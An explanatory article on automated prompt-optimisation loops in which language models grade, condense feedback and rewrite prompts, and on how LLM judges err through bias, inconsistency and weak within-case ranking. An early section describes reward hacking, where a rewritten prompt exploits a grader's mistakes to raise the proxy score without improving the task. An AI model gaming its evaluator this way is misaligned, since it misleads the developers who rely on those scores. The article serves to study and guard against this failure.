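# Chains of language models that grade, summarise and rewrite prompts, and how they fail

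## How the loop works

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it produces an answer. Part of it usually stays the same, such as a description of the task, the format of the answer and perhaps a few examples. The rest, such as a customer's question or a document to summarise, changes each time. Developers can rewrite the fixed part to change how a model behaves without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that result from training. Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to do this rewriting. In many current systems, the software consists of other language models, one of which grades the answers while another reads the grades and writes new instructions.

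People automate prompt writing because the effect of wording is hard to predict. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested different instructions on a Google model using a set of grade-school maths problems. The model got 34.0% right with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", and 58.8% with a wordier version of the same advice. It got 80.2% with the best instruction their software found, which began by telling the model to take a deep breath. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably exaggerated the differences.

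Companies today give more mundane reasons. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* reports that prompts often did not carry over from one model to another, and that even a small edit risked breaking cases that had worked. OpenAI also retires models, and its *Deprecations* page gives 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for the original GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025. The prompt will be much of what customers can still adjust from 6 January 2027, when, according to the same page, they can no longer start new jobs on OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service, which adjusts a model's weights to a customer's data.

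### One round

A round begins when the target model, which does the task, runs with the current prompt on a batch of cases. A second language model, the judge, scores each output against written criteria (the rubric) and usually adds a critique explaining what is wrong. Fifty cases yield fifty scores and fifty critiques, many of them repetitive, so a summariser, which may be a model or a few lines of code, condenses them into a short message. Another model, the rewriter, uses this message and the current prompt to write a new prompt. A rule called the acceptance gate determines whether the new prompt replaces the old one.

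```
p ← starting prompt
repeat:
    run:       for each case x in a batch,  y ← M(p, x)
    judge:     for each pair (x, y),  (score, critique) ← judge(rubric, x, y)
    condense:  message ← summariser(all scores and critiques)
    rewrite:   p_new ← rewriter(p, message)
    accept:    if Ĵ(p_new) > Ĵ(p),  then p ← p_new
until the budget runs out or Ĵ(p) is high enough
return p
```

Here *M* is the target model, and *M*(*p*, *x*) is its output on case *x* under prompt *p*. Two quantities need separate symbols. Let *ŝ*(*x*, *y*) be the score the grader gives an output and *s*(*x*, *y*) the score it deserves. Then

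```
Ĵ(p) = average over cases x of ŝ(x, M(p, x))     the proxy score
J(p) = average over cases x of s(x, M(p, x))     the task quality
```

The hat marks what the loop can measure, following the notation in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The loop tries to raise *Ĵ* in the hope that *J* will rise too. Nobody observes *J* directly, but a team can estimate it through expert review or tests written independently of the loop. These estimates are also imperfect, so Wahi wants every study to state what its independent measure covers. It is usually called reward hacking when *Ĵ* rises because the prompt exploits the grader's mistakes, without a matching gain in *J*. The clearest sign is a round in which *Ĵ* rises and *J* falls, though Wahi points out that an exploit can also leave *J* unchanged.

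The gate estimates *Ĵ* from a limited number of cases, so a new prompt can win by luck. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes naive selection, where every new prompt takes over at once, from validated selection, where the program tries candidates on separate cases and switches only if one of them beats the current prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) contains an example of validated selection. It split 100 to 300 examples into equal halves, gave the rewriter failures from the training half, and picked the winner by scores on the validation half. A third set of cases stayed untouched until the end. Only that third set is held out in the strict sense that no part of the loop may learn from it, because picking the top scorer on the validation half is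 itself a way of learning from that half.

### A loop in working code

In *Self-Evolving Agents*, Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025) build a complete loop in a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable code. OpenAI published the notebook in November 2025 as joint work with Bain. The target model, GPT-5, summarises sections of the long technical dossiers that companies must file before a regulator will approve a drug. The notebook uses about 70 sections of a sample dossier for an injection of hyperpolarised pyruvate, a substance for medical imaging. The two-sentence starting prompt tells the model that it is a summarisation assistant and should produce a summary.

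Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1:

| Grader | What it measures | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical names (code) | Share of the listed chemical names in the section that reappear, letter for letter, in the summary | 0.8 |
| Length (code) | Full marks within 20% of 100 words, fewer the further outside | 0.85 |
| Similarity (code) | Cosine similarity of summary and section, a numerical measure of how alike two texts are | 0.85 |
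| Judge (GPT-4.1) | How well the summary preserves the important technical facts, on a rubric with five bands | 0.85 |

The judge gets the section and the summary. It has no expert-written summary to compare against.

Plain code condenses the graders' results into a message. It adds a stock sentence for each code grader that fails, and includes the judge's critique only if the judge gave a failing mark. A summary can pass overall even if one grader in four fails it. If it fails overall, the message goes to the rewriter, which the notebook calls a metaprompt agent. The rewriter works from a fixed template with slots for the current prompt, the section, the summary and the reasons for failure. After the slots comes an instruction, worded the same whatever the graders found, to write a more specific prompt that makes the target model keep all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission".

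A version history stores every prompt with its number, its date, the model it ran on and, optionally, its evaluation. Developers can roll back to an earlier version, which Kwatra and colleagues recommend because optimisation does not always succeed. Rolling back deletes the later versions, so anyone who wants to study the failures must copy them first. The version history makes the check on new prompts look stronger than it is. A rewritten prompt becomes the current version immediately. The code first tests it on the section whose failure prompted the rewrite and does not compare it with its predecessor on other sections. Each section allows three attempts. If the third fails, the code rewrites the prompt once more and uses that untested version for the next section.

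According to the explanatory text, the loop ends by restoring the strongest prompt, meaning the version with the highest cumulative score. The code instead restores the version that most recently passed a section, and only prints the one with the highest cumulative score. In the published run, these are the same version.

That run covers five sections. Version 0, the original prompt, and version 1 both fail on the first section, and version 2 passes. Version 3 passes the second section, and version 5 passes the third, then the last two at the first attempt. By then the two-sentence prompt has grown into a page of rules for a summariser, including "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret, synthesize, restructure, generalize, or alter any information". The prompt now requires output identical to the input in content and structure, while the length grader's target is still about 100 words. The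 most likely source of this conflict is the fixed instruction in the rewriter's template, which calls for preservation but gives no specific guidance on length.

Kwatra and colleagues warn that grading section by section could fit the prompt too closely to the latest feedback and make it less useful in general. They would want a person to approve new prompts in a real deployment. They also run a second optimiser, GEPA, as a more robust alternative. They say it trains on one dataset and validates on another, but in their code the validation cases are the first tenth of the training cases.

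### Where the method came from

Models began writing instructions for other models about three years before that notebook. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, showed a model a handful of inputs with their correct outputs and asked what instruction could have produced them. They collected many candidate instructions and kept the one that scored best when a model followed it. Their default method was a search more than a loop, because it did this only once. They also tried further rounds, in which a model wrote variants of the leading candidates, but the top instruction tended to stay the same.

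In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) used written critiques to direct the search for better prompts. In ordinary training, a gradient shows which way to move each weight to increase the error, and the training program moves the weights the other way. Pryzant and colleagues replaced this numerical gradient with a model's critique of the prompt. Their program ran a prompt on 64 labelled examples, took the errors in groups of four, and asked a model what was wrong with the prompt that could have led to them. A second request told the model to edit the prompt to fix the problem, and a third produced paraphrases of the edited version. The program ran for six steps, carrying the best four prompts from each step into the next, a technique called beam search.

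Yang and colleagues gave their rewriter scores but no critiques. It saw a list of earlier prompts with their scores, from lowest to highest, plus a few sample problems, and had to write a better prompt. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tests this method with smaller models, reproduces one such list. In it, "The solution to this involves" scores 37, "The answer is" scores 51, and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The list doesn't explain why one prompt scores higher than another, so the model has to guess.

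A year later, *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended textual gradients to systems with several steps. A model uses the evaluation of an answer to explain how the answer should change, then uses that explanation to work out how the prompt should change. With a batch of cases, the program joins the critiques together. The procedure imitates the chain rule of calculus, which lets training programs trace an error back through the layers of a network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, and Melcer and colleagues, who later tested it, think the metaphor is misleading.

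### What people use now

Recent papers and companies repeatedly turn to GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA* as a less resource-intensive alternative to training the weights. Its rewriter reads full records of what the target model did, along with any text the grader produced. The new prompt gets a full validation run only if it beats its parent on a small batch. GEPA also keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on some of the validation cases, and draws the next parent from that pool. This keeps a prompt with one unusual strength available even when another prompt does better overall.

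SkillOpt, which *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines alongside GEPA, limits the number of additions, deletions and replacements per step, and keeps an edit only if it beats the best score so far on a separate set of cases. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instead gives the rewriter more freedom by making it an agent with its own tools.

In industry, much of this is done with DSPy, an open-source framework that uses a set of examples and a metric to search for a prompt. The project lists Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox and JetBlue among its production users. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, which is the project's own advertising, reports that Shopify made one task about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable by moving it from GPT-5 to a small open model with an optimised prompt. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*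 describes using GEPA and a similar optimiser to revise the graders' prompts until the graders agree more closely with human evaluators.

OpenAI has moved on from its 2025 design and scheduled the evaluation platform behind that notebook to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) extends revision from the prompt to everything around the model, including its tools and validation checks. Its loop ends with a ranked list of changes for a coding agent to implement. Developers commonly start by approving each change before it takes effect.

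Little of the published evidence, though, covers loops that run for months. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) observes that studies typically optimise a prompt once, against a fixed set of cases. Its own system restarts the optimisation whenever enough new feedback has come in.

### Where the score comes from

All these methods try to raise a score, and where the score comes from probably matters more than how they raise it. Agrawal and colleagues write each case as a pair (*x*, *m*), where *x* is the input and *m* is any extra information given to the grader, such as a correct answer, a rubric or a set of tests for code. There are three situations, depending on what *m* contains and who reads it.

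When a task has a **checkable answer**, ordinary code compares the model's output with it. Yang and colleagues counted correct solutions to maths problems. Pryzant and colleagues compared classifications with reference labels, which are answers treated as correct, usually because a human expert gave them. The score doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but *Ĵ* can still differ from *J* if there are few cases or the labels are wrong.

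A **judge with a reference label** grades tasks where good answers vary too much in wording for code to match them. The judge compares the model's answer with an expert's and decides whether the two agree. This is easier than judging whether an answer is good, but someone must write a reference for every case.

A **judge with no reference** has only the input, the output and the rubric. *UPA* (2026) prints the full text of one such judge prompt. It contains a question, a list of requirements and two responses, A and B, but has no slot for a correct answer. It tells the judge not to "blindly favor the first response" and offers five verdicts, from A being much better, through a tie, to B being much better. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to choose between prompts, and tries to use as few judge calls as possible by carefully picking which two prompts to compare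 next. This kind of judge is practical because a company often needs a decent prompt before it has a large set of labels.

The judge in the OpenAI notebook has no reference, but its case is fairly favourable because it can check the summary against the source section. The three code graders are exact, but they measure names, length and resemblance, and a summary can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Dropbox's practice is a hybrid in which human labels first shape the judge's prompt, and the judge can then grade new conversations that nobody has labelled.

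### Where information goes missing

Every handover in the round can lose information or change its meaning. The batch is only a sample, so a fault that doesn't appear in it never reaches the rewriter. The judge then reduces each output to a score and a few sentences. For a trial summary in the OpenAI notebook, the critique includes the sentence "Key pieces of information are missing" but doesn't identify them.

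Condensing the feedback removes further information. *Simplicity is Enough* reports a side experiment on a task in which a model must get help from an outside model without leaking a user's private details. With GPT-5 as the rewriter, the final score was 93.1% when the feedback gave separate scores for answer quality and leakage, and 85.3% when it gave only a combined score. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.3% with the combined score alone, apparently by working out from the individual outputs what was going wrong. The effect of condensing therefore depends on which model reads the feedback and whether it also sees the outputs.

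The rewriter adds material of its own, such as the notebook's fixed instruction to preserve everything, and it can delete an old instruction whose purpose the message does not mention. The judge that wrote the critiques usually also scores the new prompt at the gate. If that judge scores confident phrasing too highly, it will recommend more of it in its critiques, the rewriter will add it, and the gate will record a higher *Ĵ* even though *J* may not have changed.

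## How reliable a single judgment is

A judge's score is a measurement, and it can go wrong in two ways. The judge may waver, giving a summary 0.8 on one run and 0.7 on the next. It may also lean, giving every summary with some irrelevant feature more than it deserves. In the notation used above,

```
ŝ(x, y) = s(x, y) + bias(x, y) + noise
```

where the noise changes from call to call and averages out to zero. The loop works with *Ĵ*, an average over many cases. Four times as many cases roughly halve the noise in that average, but do nothing about a bias that all the cases share.

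### Scores and comparisons

In single-output scoring, the judge receives one output and returns a number or a pass/fail grade, as in the OpenAI notebook. In pairwise comparison, it receives two outputs and returns A, B or a tie.

Scores are convenient because a program can store them and compare a prompt from the second round with one from the ninth. But the judge has to apply the scale consistently with only a few words of rubric to define it, and some judges use only a small part of it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models rated material from 1 to 7, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring numbers. Comparing two outputs needs no scale, but their order can affect the judgment. A comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality, so a prompt can beat its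 predecessor and still be bad.

### Agreement and chance

The usual test of a judge is how often it agrees with human experts. Raw agreement can flatter a judge badly when most outputs deserve the same verdict, and Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, work through the arithmetic for a label that applies 95% of the time. Suppose an expert passes 95 of 100 outputs, and the judge also passes 95 but fails a different five:

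| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert passes | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Expert fails | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the outputs, yet the judge has caught none of the bad ones. Two raters who each handed out 95% passes at random would agree slightly more often, on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
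```

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the table, kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If both raters had passed half the outputs and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8. When a loop works, failures become rarer as the prompt improves. This raises chance agreement, so raw agreement becomes less informative over successive rounds.

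A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, handles more than two raters and ordered scales. Researchers commonly want it to reach 0.8.

Interest in model judges grew rapidly after Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, with human verdicts on which of two chatbots answered better. GPT-4 agreed with people 80–85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (81–82%), according to the summary in Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human ratings, counting a tie as a separate verdict. People agreed with each other 82.7% of the time, but their alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.478.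 GPT-4 reached 67.1% and 0.396, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, reached 71.9% and 0.426. Newer judges are somewhat closer to human raters, but the low human alpha suggests that the raters are not a reliable standard for this task.

### Order, length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues described judges that favoured an answer because of its position. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers with equal content and found that the size of this bias has changed considerably since then. A perfect judge would call every such pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature suspected of causing bias minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1.

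| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards markdown formatting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

To test the effect of answer order, Soumik showed each judge 50 pairs of identical answers, and no judge leaned towards either position by more than 0.04. Order can still change individual verdicts, because a judge that switches to the first answer on some pairs and to the second on others may show no lean on average. Soumik also ran 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, so swapping the answers changed its verdict on roughly one pair in six. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 3% to 14%.

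Small judges can be much less reliable. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers, for example by cutting sentences, altering numbers or removing names, so the right verdict was clear. When the order of the two answers was swapped, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict on 63% of English items and 48% of Swahili ones. The test used ten original answers per language, so the gap between languages is only a rough estimate. The model's average lean towards one position was below 0.1 in both languages, so it would have passed a check for position bias alone.

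The length test compared short answers of about 64 words with versions padded to about 178 words, which elaborated without adding facts. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges can therefore detect when a longer answer contains more, but some still favour padding. The direction of the length bias depends on the model, so no standard correction will work for all judges.

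**Formatting** had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred content in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullets and bold type, to the same content in plain prose. To test whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the same four model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The human benchmark is weak, since the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap is large at the top of the models' range. The preference also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 had a bias of +1.00 on maths questions and none on creative writing, so some of the measured bias may reflect a real readability advantage in technical answers.

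Judges can also neglect the evidence they should be checking. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) replaced the picture in image questions with a black one, so the judge had nothing to check the answer against. On average, Gemini 3 Pro deducted 91% of the marks it could have, and GPT-5.1 deducted 19%.

### Who wrote the text

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, minus a baseline from pairs in which it had written neither answer. Among 20 models, the more capable ones did not show less self-preference,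 and in some comparisons they showed more. Asking judges to compare the answers one dimension at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The method's weak point is how it decides that two answers are equally good. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66, so some apparent self-preference could reflect real differences in quality that the models missed. Three human experts, who sorted answers into groups of equal quality, agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

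Chae and colleagues tested self-preference without any prose. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and each model chose 20 of them, 30 times. Every model then rated all 300 selections three times without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded the two judges that used little of the scale, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

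These results are consistent with each other if judges respond to a familiar style, which the second experiment deliberately removed, or if the first experiment didn't fully control for real differences in quality. Neither study shows which explanation is right. The question matters less for a prompt loop, because the old and new prompts usually run on the same target model. A judge's preference for that model's writing then adds about the same amount to both scores and largely cancels in the comparison. A preference for length or bullet points doesn't cancel, because the new prompt can include instructions to produce them.

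Telling a judge who made a selection had a clearer effect on its scores. Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The label moved the score by 0.43 points on average, and the true source moved it by 0.02. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first and GPT-5.5 only the second. In a repeat with research proposals, scored on ten-point scales, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Prompts can usually leave out authorship to avoid this effect, since a judge rarely needs to know who wrote what it is grading.

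### The same input again

Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, so a model acting as a judge can return different verdicts on identical input. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each model's verdicts agreed across runs. The models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article and, in a separate task, chose the better of two MT-Bench conversations.

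| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test proprietary models, which may well be more consistent.

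Two possible remedies are to take a majority vote over several runs and to switch off the randomness. On the summaries, voting raised Qwen3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and DeepSeek's from 69.8% to 72.3%, with good and bad summaries weighted equally. If Qwen3's mistakes had been independent from one run to the next, a majority vote over three runs would have been right about 89% of the time. Most of its mistakes must therefore recur across runs, and voting cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

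With randomness switched off, Qwen3 scored 79.2% and DeepSeek scored 69.3%. These drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier read them as a loss of performance. The better reason for caution is that giving the same verdict every time makes a judge look reliable without making it more likely to be correct, and hides its uncertainty from readers of the score.

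### Which remedies worked for which judges

Soumik's study, published in April 2026, also compared nine ways of reducing bias. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so the judge models are now old. One method presents each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Another gives the judge a rubric with five criteria. A third asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and a fourth, the combined method, uses all three.

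Soumik measured agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial attractions. The figures are percentages:

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, step by step | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
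| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning alone remains significant under one of Soumik's two statistical tests. Llama's gain is less certain. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, though 400 pairs were too few to detect improvements smaller than four or five points. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.549, and cost about a fifteenth as much per verdict as Claude with the same method.

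The same method made three of the five judges worse on LLMBar. Ties explain much of this. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while every judge except Claude did so 3–4% of the time under the plain prompt. Running both orders produces more ties, which brings these judges closer to the human labels. But when one answer is plainly better, the extra ties replace correct verdicts, and checking both orders alone lowered all five judges' scores on LLMBar. A team should therefore work out how often a tie is the right answer in its own task before adopting this method.

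Step-by-step reasoning was the safest method because it didn't lower any judge's agreement on either test. It also reduced Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No method reduced the preference for length in every judge. The combined method raised GPT-4o's length preference from −0.04 to +0.28, so a method that reduces one bias can introduce another. A rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by about two points at most, but lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by eight points.

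### A task where judges do little better than chance

The subject being judged can matter more than any of these adjustments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test keeps only the 92 pairs that the researchers scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart, which should be the easy cases.

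The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite of two proposals 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by drawing each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not taken part in the discussion that decided the favourite. In the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests of agents, scored near chance. Almost all the models tested came within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results.

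With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Both the researchers and the model might also have scored higher with more effort. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote very little before answering and could not search the web.

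Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one fits it. A judge in a prompt loop usually has the harder task of comparing two answers to the same request.

A single judge's reliability also depends on what it is asked to grade in a summary. Qwen3 agreed fairly well with experts on whether a summary was factually consistent with its article (an alpha of 0.73), but models' agreement with experts on fluency was low and sometimes negative. An overall score that combines such criteria therefore includes both good and bad measurements. High agreement on one kind of question doesn't justify using the judge on another, so a team needs some expert labels from its own task.

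### Correcting for known errors

Those labels also allow a correction. Suppose each output either deserves to pass or doesn't. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If *θ* is the true pass rate, the judge will pass some good outputs and some bad ones, and the observed pass rate *q* is

```
q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)
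```

Solving for *θ* gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

```
true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 passes 66% of outputs, the corrected share of good outputs is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. Out of 100 outputs, the judge would then pass 54 of the 60 good ones and 12 of the 40 bad ones, which adds up to the observed 66.

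The correction applies only to the average. It cannot identify the 12 bad outputs that the judge passed, so it does not improve the critiques. Its accuracy also depends heavily on how well the team knows the two error rates. A specificity of 0.7 measured on 40 bad outputs could plausibly be anything from 0.56 to 0.84, which would put the corrected pass rate anywhere from 48% to 68%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible.

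A gate that only compares two prompts may not need the corrected figure. As long as each of the judge's error rates is the same for both prompts, the prompt with more good outputs still gets the higher expected score. But the measured difference shrinks with this judge from a true improvement of five percentage points to three, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

All this assumes that the error rates haven't changed since the team measured them. A new prompt changes the outputs, and may produce more of the mistakes that the judge tends to miss. If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while 60% of the outputs still deserve to pass, the judge will pass 70%. The old correction turns that into 67%, an apparent gain of seven points even though the outputs are no better.

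## Whether a judge can pick the better of two similar candidates

When a rewriter changes one sentence of a prompt, most of the target model's outputs change only a little. The acceptance gate runs the old and new prompts on the same cases, so its decision depends on whether the judge can rank two similar outputs for the same input. Agreement with people across many different outputs doesn't test this, because some inputs are harder than others, and a judge whose scores only track that difficulty will still agree with experts fairly well.

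Suppose prompts A and B each produce summaries of three documents:

| Document | Task quality, A | Task quality, B | Judge's score, A | Judge's score, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Across the six summaries, the correlation between the judge's scores and task quality is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet the judge prefers A's summary every time, even though B's is always better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that raw agreement overstated the abilities of 21 judges, but correcting for chance wouldn't reveal the problem here. With a pass mark of 0.6, the judge and the experts would agree on all six summaries, so kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 1.

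### Recovery

A more direct test is to let the judge choose and then measure the quality of what it chose. In best-of-*n* selection, a model produces *n* candidates for one input and the program keeps the one with the highest judge score. Recovery is the share of the available improvement that this captures:

```
recovery = (Q_judge − Q_base) / (Q_best − Q_base)
```

*Q_judge* is the average quality of the judge's choices, *Q_best* is the average quality of the best candidate for each input, and *Q_base* is the average quality without a judge, using either a random candidate or the first one the model produced. If the base is a random candidate, a recovery of 0 means the judge does no better than choosing at random.

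In a simple case, recovery equals a correlation. Suppose the candidates for one input are independent draws, and that judge score and task quality are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that their relationship is a straight line plus noise. Let *ρ* be their correlation within the input, and let quality have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If we rescale the scores *S* to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the quality of candidate *i* is

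```
Q_i = μ + σ × (ρ × S_i + √(1 − ρ²) × W_i)
```

where *W* is the part of quality that the score contains no information about. It averages zero and is independent of the scores. Selection looks only at *S*, so the winner's *W* still averages zero. The winner's *S* averages *m_n*, the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Therefore

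```
random candidate:   μ
judge's choice:     μ + ρ × σ × m_n
best candidate:     μ + σ × m_n
recovery = (ρ × σ × m_n) / (σ × m_n) = ρ
```

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 within each input captures 30% of the available improvement, whether it chooses from two candidates or twenty, because the number of candidates cancels out of the formula. The formula doesn't include the correlation across all outputs. Real scores depart from these assumptions, most obviously because judges use round numbers and often give two candidates the same score.

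### Four answers to one question

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured recovery on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each question had four ordinary answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared GPT-5's choices with the quality scores that came with the dataset, which are only a proxy for true quality.

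The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same question it was 0.27, and recovery, measured against a random choice, was 21.0%. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The two correlations differ because 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's, was between questions. GPT-5 was fairly good at recognising which questions had drawn good answers, but this doesn't help a loop choose between two attempts at the same case.

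Including very bad answers in a test can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each question, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the four ordinary answers. A team that validates its judge on a mixture of good and terrible outputs will get similarly inflated results.

Landesberg then tested five other judges on 500 of the questions:

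| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a question | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

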